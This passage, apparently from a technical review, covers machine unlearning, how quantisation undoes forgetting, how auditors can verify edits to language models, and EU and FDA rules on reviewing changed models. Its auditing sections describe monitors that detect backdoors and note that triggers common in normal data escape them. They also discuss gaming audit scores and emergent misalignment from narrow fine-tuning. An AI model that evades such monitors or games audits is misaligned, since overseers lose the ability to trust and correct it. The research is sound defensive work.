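BCF is a poor guide to how much forgetting will last. FOM-UL had the highest BCF but only tied with SURE at 4 bits, and its memorisation score rose by more than SURE's. LUNAR's BCF was more than twice that of either full-model method, but rounding undid more of its forgetting than of theirs.

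One reason is that the BCF doesn't reflect how many weights were edited. An edit to ten million weights with a BCF of 5.6% changes 560,000 stored values, while an edit to a billion weights with a BCF of 0.7% changes seven million. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Ranjan and colleagues report that the median change in FOM-UL's edited weights was 0.59 of a grid step, so at least half of the weights moved at least that far. If the weights were evenly spread between boundaries, about 30% or more should have crossed one.

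#### A minimum size for each change

Sadhu and colleagues enlarge the changes directly. Their method, MANSU, traces which parts of the model contribute most to answers about the forget set and selects ten blocks. In those blocks, it freezes the 1% of weights that matter most to the retain set and trains the rest. The final edit covers about 3.2% of the model. Concentrating the edit in this way would by itself let each weight move only about 5.6 times as far, so after training MANSU raises every change smaller than the NF4 step of 0.00084 to that size.

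The tests used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After deletion with the ordinary gradient-based methods, quantisation raised accuracy by about five to seven percentage points. After MANSU, it lowered accuracy by four points. Methods that did not enforce a minimum change but still survived quantisation had mostly had little effect before it, reducing accuracy by an average of 1.6 points.

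MANSU's general-knowledge score stayed within three points of the original model's, although Sadhu and colleagues had set a limit of two. By their formula, moving 3.2% of the weights by a full step should do about 4,500 times the permitted damage, so the formula must greatly overstate the harm in this case, perhaps because MANSU freezes the most sensitive weights.

The paper also states that the minimum size guarantees that every change survives quantization. But NF4's grid points are unevenly spaced, so a shift equal to the narrowest gap may not move a weight across a wider one.

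| Method | Concentrates the change? | Enlarges the change? | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | Yes, in selected modules | Yes, with a higher learning rate | Reproduction of novels fell from 66.0 to 0.0 |
| QUAIL | No | Tries to, through the logits | Reproduction of news fell from 24.4 to 24.2 |
| Low-rank adapters | In a few directions, but many weights | Yes, with a higher learning rate | Reproduction of novels fell from 41.2 to 20.3 |
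| FOM-UL | Yes, in selected layers | Yes, within those layers | Memorisation of 2.44, against 2.42 for SURE |
| MANSU | Yes, in 3.2% of weights | Yes, with a minimum size | Rounding lowered accuracy by 4 points |

The first three rows compare training with each method to the same training without it. The tests and models differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. But the methods with clear gains all made the changes larger, and the two with the strongest results also restricted where they made them.

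### Suppression and erasure

Surviving quantisation doesn't prove that an edit erased anything. An edit can instead suppress the old answer by adding a strong signal, which rounding may preserve.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found evidence that two factual editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, suppress the old answers. They made thousands of edits to three language models, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. For each combination of method and model, they trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. The training rewarded masks that restored the old answers, zeroed few weights and left other behaviour unchanged.

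The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On edits not used to train the masks, the model preferred the old answer in 68% to 82% of cases after masking, compared with at most 7.2% before. The test facts covered the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so a mask may have learned which kinds of answer to favour. But it couldn't have learned what a particular person absent from the training facts had discovered, so that information must have survived the edit.

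Holmov and colleagues also traced the signals inside two of the models. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times its normal size. Later layers attended too strongly to this signal, while other parts of the network processed the fact much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on the excess attention.

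Suppression may be enough to correct an outdated marathon record, but not to delete personal data.

#### Looking for what remains

Sadhu and colleagues propose a measure that looks inside the model. They score how much each connection in the selected blocks contributes to the forgotten answers, before and after the edit, and calculate

(total change in the scores) / (total size of the original scores).

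A score near 0 means that the old mechanism is still intact, even if the model now refuses to answer. A score near 1 or above means that it has largely broken down. MANSU scored 1.143 when it edited the blocks it had located and 0.743 when it edited a random selection of the same size, although the model's answers showed equal forgetting in both cases. This supports the view that location affects erasure more than it affects answers. General damage can also produce a high score, so Sadhu and colleagues check the rest of the network too. The measure also cannot detect information stored outside the connections it examines.

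Token embeddings are one place that most methods ignore. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested whether the knowledge they contain makes a deleted concept easier to relearn. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of a few thousand words into shared directions and finds the directions used mainly by words connected with the concept. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" were

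2 × (school direction) + 3 × (Harry Potter direction) + remainder,

EMBER would subtract the second term and keep the others. For any one concept, it changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary.

The researchers tried to remove 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two language models. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept and tested them with multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. With earlier methods, the Llama model's accuracy returned to 70–76%. With EMBER combined with a related edit to the inner layers, it returned only to 35%. A model that had never encountered the concept would also learn something from the paragraphs, so the ten points above guessing may not be leftover knowledge.

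Editing only the embeddings, with EMBER, wasn't enough. Before any relearning, the Llama model still answered 45.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.1% when EMBER was combined with the inner-layer edit. Adding random noise to the same embeddings left accuracy at 76.9%, so the direction of the change mattered. These results suggest that an edit like the clinical one described earlier, which changed embeddings but left the encoder frozen, may leave much of its target in place.

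### Small changes or lasting ones

A tight limit on the norm works against permanence. Take a matrix with a million weights up to 1 in size, a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.125, and an L2 limit of 1. To be sure of changing a weight's stored value in the intended direction, wherever the weight starts, the editor has to move it by a full step. The limit allows this for only 64 weights, because √64 × 0.125 = 1. In general, the number is

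(B / step)².

An L∞ limit below 0.125 would not allow any weight to move by a full rounding step. A count budget of 1% lets the editor move 10,000 weights by a full step each. The L2 distance of this edit is 12.5, far over the norm limit, but every change survives rounding. A sparse edit with large changes can satisfy a count budget and last, provided the changes don't ruin the model's other abilities.

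Rounding can also push an edit over its budget. If the editor spreads the L2 limit evenly, each of the million weights moves by 0.001. About 8,000 of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.125, so the quantised matrices are about 11.2 apart, although the full-precision matrices are only 1 apart. An operator who runs a quantised model should measure the update between the quantised versions and repeat the forgetting tests on the version people will use. If the developer publishes the full-precision weights, other people can choose their own format, and a test at one precision doesn't show whether the forgetting lasts at another.

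## What can an auditor verify about a changed model?

An operator can report that an edit stayed within its budget and that the forgetting persisted after quantisation. How much of this an auditor can check depends mainly on the access the operator provides. An auditor with the checkpoints from before and after the edit can establish far more than one who can only query the finished model, but even with full access, an auditor cannot prove every part of a deletion claim.

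### Comparing two checkpoints

An auditor who has the weight files of both the original and the changed model can subtract one from the other and check the budget directly. For a model with seven billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, this means reading 28 gigabytes.

An auditor first has to check that they have the right files, which they can do with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that is typically 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the operator published the hash of the original checkpoint before the edit, the auditor can confirm that the file they received is that checkpoint. A hash doesn't measure the size of a change, though, because raising one weight by a thousandth alters it as completely as replacing the whole model.

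A hash tree can also show where a model changed. The operator splits the parameters into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. With a million blocks of 7,000 parameters, the tree is about 20 levels high. If an edit changes one block, the operator sends the auditor the old block, the new block and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. The auditor uses these to recalculate the old and new roots. If both match the published roots, every other block must be unchanged. The operator sends about 29 kilobytes instead of 28 gigabytes, and the rest of the model stays secret.

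The saving depends on where the changes are. A merged rank-1 adapter can change every weight in its matrix, so the operator would have to send every block of that matrix. Changing a random 0.1% of the model's weights would also alter almost every block.

### Signed records and their gaps

The operator digitally signs the hash of each new checkpoint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it. For every edit, a change log can record the old and new hashes, the size of the update, the number format, the date and the reason. If each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later hashes. An auditor also needs such a log to add up the sizes of successive edits.

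A signature on a log entry such as "removed this patient's records" proves only that the operator wrote the entry, which may still be false. The operator could also keep a second log, or edit a separate copy of the model without recording it. Publishing the log entries makes a second log harder to hide, but it doesn't reveal unrecorded edits.

The log also doesn't show which model is answering users. An auditor can send prompts to the service and compare the answers with those of the logged checkpoint, but a thousand matching answers don't rule out a different model for rare requests. Some processors can sign a statement of which files they have loaded, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. If the service runs a quantised version, its hash will differ from the full-precision model's, so the auditor also has to repeat the quantisation.

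When an update is meant to delete data from a model, comparing checkpoints requires somebody to keep the old one, which still holds that data. The operator could let an auditor measure the update and sign the result, then destroy the old file and keep only its hash, but nobody could repeat the measurement afterwards.

### Reading the difference

A list of changed weights is exact but hard to understand. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried to work out, without seeing the training data, what a model had learned from fine-tuning. For two matrices in each layer, they subtracted the original weights from the new ones and kept the 20 strongest directions of each difference. They then ran the new model on ordinary conversations and recorded how closely its activations aligned with each direction. They flagged a later conversation if any token's alignment with a direction fell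 outside the range seen so far, then widened the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more conversations. If the conversations are all of the same general kind, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the rate is at most about 0.26%.

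Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that had unlearned a topic and models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular word or phrase. The second column shows how often the monitor reacted to questions about the unlearned topic or to the backdoor's trigger.

| Change to the model | Detected | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by low-rank adapter, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
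| Backdoor by low-rank adapter, several triggers at once | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by training all weights, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoor by training all weights, several triggers at once | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
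| Trained to block harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The paper's headline range for backdoors, 93% to 100%, leaves out the 66.67% result. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did badly there because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. It did much better with other trigger words. This suggests that if a trigger appears while the monitor is learning the normal range, the monitor will treat the backdoor as normal.

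Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces about 5,000 false alarms in a million conversations. If ten of the million conversations contain a real trigger, an investigator has to look through about 5,000 alarms to find them.

The same directions can give an auditor leads before a model's release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had another language model describe those that lined up most and least with each direction. In the Chinese model Qwen, 26 directions had to do with emoji, compared with one or two in the others. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, and the others did so in 26% and 6%. However, none of the directions in OLMo, another of the three models, had a political description, even though political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this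 data may not have changed OLMo's behaviour much. They also point out that this kind of search can't find a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains its trigger.

#### Training a model to describe its own edit

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 rank-1 updates to a language model. Each update taught the model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these updates to train a separate adapter and kept the other 100 for testing. With the adapter added, an edited model was supposed to name its hidden topic when asked what topic it had been trained on.

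A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the edited model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, a kind of trigger absent from its training. It also worked on updates of higher rank. Its results on updates to all the weights were good for one model and noticeably worse for another.

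Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to name the headline behind a set of news stories. It also worked well, but an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless for the other, so an auditor would need to know roughly what to look for. Every test update for the first task had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure how often the adapter would wrongly report one for a harmless edit. An auditor would need to know that rate before accusing anyone.

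### Why the parameters can't prove deletion

Thudi and colleagues argue in five steps that even an auditor who could interpret every change perfectly could not tell from the changes whether a model had been trained without a particular record.

1. A model could have come from a dataset if there is a valid training log that leads to it. The log lists the checkpoints along the way and the batch of examples for each step.
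2. A verifier checks the log by repeating each step and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Different hardware rounds differently, so the verifier has to accept small errors.
3. Each step depends on the average effect of its batch, and the averages of large batches are close together. A batch without the record can therefore nearly reproduce a step that used it.
4. The operator has the original log, so they can replace every batch that contains the record and leave all the checkpoints as they were.
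5. The new log passes the check, although nobody has retrained or even changed the model.

Neither the final parameters nor the whole series of checkpoints can prove that the record was absent, so the auditor has to examine the procedure.

The third step rests on a standard inequality. If the effects of single examples have a total variance of σ², the chance that the average over b examples lies more than ε from the overall mean is at most

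σ² / (bε²).

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues tried it on a small classifier of handwritten digits by drawing random batches that left out a chosen image and keeping the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were about 0.000001 away from the logged ones. When they drew from only 1,000 of the training images, about a sixtieth of the total, the distance stayed below 0.0001.

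#### How far the argument reaches

The experiment forged individual steps in a small network, not the complete log of a language model. Thudi and colleagues accept that a stricter check might defeat their attack, and they expect an arms race between forgers and verifiers. One such check would use software that always rounds the same way. An honest log would then reproduce exactly, and a step off by a millionth would fail. The proof shows that forgeries can reach any accuracy short of perfect, but it assumes very large batches and an unlimited supply of new examples.

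Suppose a model recites someone's phone number. Some peculiar choice of other examples might lead to exactly the same parameters, but ordinary retraining without the number would almost never do so. Certified removal compares probabilities, so merely being able to reach the same model without the number doesn't meet its standard. This answers the claim that an operator could unlearn by doing nothing. It also supports the main conclusion, because the probability of producing a given model depends on the procedure and can't be determined from one file. Thudi and colleagues make the related point that a certified method still needs evidence that the operator ran it.

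Forbidding changes to old logs wouldn't be enough, in their view, because the operator could write a new one, and a rule against training twice would be hard to enforce. An auditor with a signed log of the original training run would still catch the crudest forgery, because every checkpoint in the supposed retraining would be identical, or almost identical, to one in the original run.

### Proving that a computation took place

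An auditor who has the original checkpoint, the data and the program can rerun the edit and check whether the result matches the changed model. Cryptographic proofs are meant for cases where the operator can't share these things. The operator publishes hashes of the old checkpoint, the new checkpoint and the data, then proves that running a stated program on the old checkpoint and the data produces the new checkpoint. A proof that reveals nothing else about the files is called a zero-knowledge proof. Methods for checking a computation without fully trusting whoever ran it are called verifiable computation.

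Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose an operator multiplies two matrices, A and B, with 4,096 rows and columns each, and reports the product C. Repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications. An auditor can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong and the numbers in r come from a large enough range, the test almost always fails. Practical proof systems combine checks of this kind with cryptography that hides the matrices. They usually work with whole numbers, so the operator also has to prove that any rounding followed the rules.

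The operator does most of the computation, since the proof has to cover every step of the program. A single training step on 1,000 tokens takes roughly 21 trillion multiplications in a model with seven billion parameters. At an assumed speed of ten million proved multiplications a second, proving them one by one would take 24 days. Shortcuts like the random test reduce this a great deal, but unlearning may take hundreds of steps. Proving that an update is within an L2 budget can take much less computation than proving the training that produced it, because it needs only about one multiplication per parameter. At the same speed that takes 12 minutes, plus the time to prove that the hashes are right, which can be longer.

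Thudi and colleagues recommended verifiable computation but expected that checking a whole training run would cost too much for an ordinary user, so they suggested that a trusted regulator could do it instead. They also pointed out that, however good the cryptography, a proof can show that a computation used certain data but not why the operator chose that data. The operator might have selected batches to imitate the deleted record, or the retain set might contain another copy of it. To rule out these possibilities, an auditor also has to know where the data came from.

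### Comparing the old and new answers

Another kind of evidence comes from the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, calculate the log-probability gap

G = the average over the answer's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log p(token)],

where p₀ is the original model and p the unlearned one. If the original gave each token a probability of 80% and the unlearned model gives it 0.2%, the gap is log 400, or about 6. For text that the edit didn't affect, the gap is close to zero. The operator calculates G for the forget set and the retain set, and the evidence is the separation between them. The audit score is the chance that a random forget example has a larger gap than a random retain example, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

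Tiwary and colleagues judged eleven unlearning methods by this score and by forgetting, retention and leakage, which here means revealing which data somebody asked to delete. They used a collection of questions about fictional authors. To test for leakage, they tried to distinguish the model's answers about deleted authors from its answers about authors who had never been in the data. Refusals, repetition and nonsense are all signs that an author was deleted.

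| Criterion | Methods that met it | Partly met it | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| No leakage | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Forgetting | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Retention | 1 | 0 | 10 |

None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. The only one that met the retention criterion, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", revealed which authors were deleted. Three others met every criterion except retention.

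The gap is weak evidence of deletion because it measures only how much the answers changed. Lowering one bias in the clinical classifier by 1,000 would produce a very large gap for the targeted disease while leaving all the information in the encoder. An operator can also train a model to score well on the audit, and the remedy that Tiwary and colleagues propose does this. Its first stage, GapWiden, continues training until the gap is at least 6 on the forget set and near zero on the retain set. This increases leakage. For gradient ascent, the attacker's score rose from 0.10 to 0.30 above chance.

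#### A remedy that keeps the old model

The second stage, GapVeil, hides the change from users. The original model drafts every answer, and the service calculates the draft's gap. If the gap is above a threshold, the service rejects the draft and asks the original model for another that avoids the rejected draft's content words. If three more drafts fail, it returns whichever of the four had the smallest gap.

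When an eight-billion-parameter model had to forget a tenth of the authors, the two stages raised the average retention score from 0.631 to 0.955 and the average protection against leakage from 0.753 to 0.993. Retention rose because the original model writes the answers. On a set of news articles, where the forget and retain sets had more in common, the filter also blocked legitimate answers, and retention fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

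This may be a reasonable way to suppress answers, but it doesn't remove the data. The model that still holds the data stays in service and writes every answer, while the unlearned model serves only as a detector. Anyone who obtained the original model's weights could question it without the filter. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could use the gap to extract the data that people had asked to delete, so they assume that the weights stay secret and consider the method unsuitable for open models.

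The filter can also replace a true answer with a false one. Asked whether a fictional geologist held a teaching post, the original model correctly named her university, but with the filter its answer was that she had no tie to any educational institution. For a real person, the filter would replace a disclosure of private information with a false statement.

### Testing the deletion method

An auditor can test an unlearning method on deletions where the right answer is known, rather than rely on the operator's own score. Sarmasarkar and colleagues do this by training and unlearning repeatedly, then guessing which batches were in the forget set. Their guesses give a lower limit on ε, the number that sets how much an unlearned model may differ from the retrained reference.

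A simple case shows how. Suppose the auditor chooses one of two possible forget sets at random, and then tries to tell from the unlearned model which it was. Each result may differ from the reference by ε, so the two may differ from each other by up to 2ε. With the small exception probability set to zero, the auditor's accuracy can then be at most

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)).

If the auditor is right 95% of the time over a very large number of trials, ε must be at least 1.47, so an operator who promised ε = 1 has broken that promise. With fewer trials, this minimum is lower to allow for lucky guesses. Guessing many batches at once can give a much higher minimum, and the auditor may abstain where the evidence is weak.

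The limits on ε were often above 50 for methods without a guarantee. At ε = 50, one probability may be about 5 × 10²¹ times another, which is no protection. The limits for certified methods were very small, but a better guessing method might raise them.

The auditor that Sarmasarkar and colleagues call "black-box" has far more access than a member of the public. It has the initial weights and the order of the training data, and it can run training and unlearning any number of times. Its verdict also applies to the unlearning method in general, so an operator with an excellent method could still ignore a particular person's request.

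#### When a real deletion leaves no visible trace

An auditor's test can miss a real deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, researchers trained 502 models on two datasets, retraining without one chosen example at a time, so they knew that the deletions were real. A standard test of whether an example had been in the training data missed many of them. For 7.8% of the examples, the test detected the deletion only when it used internal values outside the 36 dimensions that feed the classifier's output layer. Other deletions went undetected with every set of measurements the researchers tried. An auditor who sees only the model's answers could therefore wrongly accuse an honest operator of failing to delete data.

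The paper also gives a minimum number of measurements. Suppose an auditor wants a separate score for each of n possible deletions, and calculates every score as a weighted sum of the same d measurements. If a score's response to the wrong deletion may be at most a fraction ρ of its response to the right one, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

For 10,000 records and ρ = 0.1, the auditor needs at least 99 measurements. If the scores must not respond to wrong deletions at all, it needs at least 10,000. Taking more measurements than these minimums doesn't guarantee success.

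A deletion test can also miss partial deletion. Suppose a person asks an operator to delete two records. A score that reacts only to the first record would pass an operator who deleted that record and kept the second, even though the score perfectly separates full deletion from no deletion. The auditor has to try the score on partial deletions before trusting it.

The researchers compared unlearning methods on an artificial task in which every colour appears once with every shape, and the model has to forget one combination, such as a red circle. They tested 20 baselines, and only retraining from scratch handled every possible deletion.

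### How many inspections are enough?

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who, unlike those discussed so far, deletes data only as thoroughly as is profitable. The operator chooses ε, and the auditor, who can't observe it, chooses how many tests to run. If any test fails, the operator pays a fine and must redo the deletion properly.

Strict deletion costs the operator accuracy. In the model, the loss is

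Gη² / ε,

where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G depends on the model. Doubling the share quadruples the loss, unless the operator lets ε become four times larger. Operators therefore delete less thoroughly as requests increase, and this produces what Lin and colleagues call an audit paradox. Weak deletion is easier to detect, so the auditor may do best to run fewer tests when there are more requests.

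For example, if each test has a 20% chance of catching a violation, the auditor needs 11 tests for a 90% chance of catching it at least once. If deletion becomes so careless that each test has a 50% chance, four tests are enough. The auditor saves money, but people's data is less well protected. The paradox is about how best to use an auditor's resources, and it does not imply that fewer inspections improve compliance.

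Lin and colleagues note that audits in China have recently decreased while deletion requests have grown, as their model would predict. A smaller budget or a change of priorities could also have reduced the number of audits. They also find that an auditor does better by announcing how intense inspections will be, because the operator then takes this into account when choosing how much to delete, a deterrent that surprise inspections lack. The formula for the operator's loss comes from theory about convex models and would need testing before anyone used it to plan inspections of large language models.

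### Where a small update helps

Of the three claims implied by "auditable", a small update mainly helps with listing what changed. Limits on the number and location of changed parameters shorten both that list and the proof that everything else stayed the same. A limit on distance makes the changes smaller, but the auditor still has to compare just as many numbers. A simple update is also not necessarily easier to interpret. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, the backdoor that their monitor detected least often was a low-rank one.

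How easily an auditor can check the procedure depends on how much computation it involves. ROME calculates its final change with one formula, so an auditor who has the key, the new value and the table of common keys can reproduce that step directly. The clinical edit can change only 0.19% of the model's parameters, but every training step runs the text through all twelve encoder layers. A limit on training steps therefore helps an auditor repeat or prove an edit more than a limit on changed parameters does.

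A small update can make forgetting harder to demonstrate. Tiwary and colleagues observe that methods that limit how far the probability of the forgotten text can fall also keep the audit gap small, which leaves the operator with less evidence. The strongest evidence, a certificate of removal, requires so much noise that the change would exceed almost any budget.

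## When must a changed model be reviewed again?

An edit may need another official review before use, even if an auditor has already checked it. The test for this depends on what the model is for. For general-purpose models in the EU, the test is mainly how much computing power the change used. For high-risk systems and medical devices, it is how the change affects compliance or safety. US bank supervisors leave most of the judgement to the bank, while the EU grades changes to banks' internal models largely by their effect on capital requirements. None of these rules limits how many parameters may change or by how much.

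### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who modifies another organisation's model can also become a provider, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

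The modification has to cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model,

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations. A modifier may not know the second figure or be able to estimate it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. These come to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²². For an ordinary model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, the fallback is ten times stricter than a third of the real figure, so the modifier gains by finding out the real one.

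Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A modifier would have to train the whole model on another five trillion tokens to reach it. An edit that uses ten million tokens takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

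As with the clinical edit, freezing most of the parameters saves little compute. If the edited weights are in the first layer, the editor skips only the calculation of changes for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the total compute.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the changes made and the new training data, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the original provider may still have duties.

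The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), by lawyers at Orrick, notes that any further training by that provider, including fine-tuning after release, is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. But the provider has to keep the documentation up to date throughout that life, so even a small edit may call for a new entry. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

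#### Can a little compute make a significant change?

A modifier can greatly change a model's behaviour with far less compute than the threshold. Soligo and colleagues trained a model on only 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it also gave misaligned answers to general questions. Assuming 500 tokens per example, one pass through them would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for an eight-billion-parameter model, less than a millionth of its threshold.

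It isn't clear whether a change that takes so little compute could make someone a provider. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification exceeds a third of the original compute. On that reading, a change made with the 6,000 examples wouldn't make someone a provider. But the Commission also calls for a case-by-case assessment. On the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the threshold as the point above which a change is generally presumed to be significant. A regulator could therefore still find a change below the threshold significant. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

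The compute test is practical because a modifier can apply it before starting work, without testing the finished model's capabilities. A limit on changed parameters would be just as easy to apply, but it would miss dangerous changes too, since altering one weight can ruin some language models. Testing the finished model would catch more of these changes but take more work.

A modifier who stays below the threshold may still have duties under other rules. If the model becomes part of a high-risk system, the AI Act applies a different test to the whole system, and that test does not depend on compute.

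### High-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or arrange a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. An employer could make such a modification without changing any parameters, for instance by using a system built to schedule shifts to decide whom to dismiss. An edit to every parameter might not be substantial if the provider had planned it and the system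 still met all the requirements.

A provider plans a change in advance by describing it in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. Under Article 43, changes planned this way are not substantial modifications when a system continues to learn after release. A provider could include a parameter-change budget in the plan. But a promise to change no more than 1% of the weights would not, on its own, show that the system will stay accurate.

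Under Article 25, a customer who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A bank that edits a loan-scoring system it bought could therefore take on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, however little compute the edit used.

#### When the rules start to apply

The provider's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered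 by EU safety law.

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, because their grace period has a fixed end. The Act's introductory text treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If a company releases a loan-scoring system in 2026 and makes a substantial edit in 2029, the whole system comes under the high-risk rules for the first time. A company with an old system therefore has a strong reason to avoid edits that affect compliance, even edits that change only a few parameters.

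### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that uses AI, before manufacturers can sell them. Under the most common route, known as 510(k), a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The riskiest devices need full approval, and the test for them is broader, covering any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

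Smaller changes don't need a new submission, but the manufacturer still has to document them in its quality records. For fully approved devices, it also reports them to the FDA periodically.

Manufacturers who expect to make frequent updates to a model can ask for permission in advance. Congress created the legal basis for this in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what a plan for AI should include. The plan has three parts and covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA reviews it together with the device.

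- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the changed device should have.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It includes acceptance criteria, which are test results that the manufacturer commits to in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

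Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. The software can also make them automatically. The guidance is not binding, but the law itself requires a new submission when a change falls outside the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the exemption for approved devices also requires the device to remain safe and effective.

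#### An example from the guidance

Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes one of the FDA's examples, software that monitors patients and sounds an alarm. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within set margins.

Suppose the original model detects 95% of emergencies, and the plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most one percentage point. A retrained model that detects 94.5% and gives a third fewer false alarms meets the criteria, and one that detects 92% fails, regardless of how many weights changed. Predicting emergencies before they begin would be a new function outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA to add it.

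The number of emergencies in the test matters more here than the number of changed parameters. If a model's true sensitivity is 94.5%, a test with 200 emergencies has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it can't reliably distinguish an acceptable model from one that detects 92% of them. With 10,000 emergencies, the margin is about 0.4 points.

#### Where a parameter budget could fit

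A manufacturer could write a parameter-change budget into the modification protocol, for instance by allowing retraining to change only the last layer. This would make the planned change easier to describe and would rule out some faults in advance. FDA inspectors could also check that the manufacturer had kept to the budget by comparing two files. The manufacturer would still have to run the performance tests.

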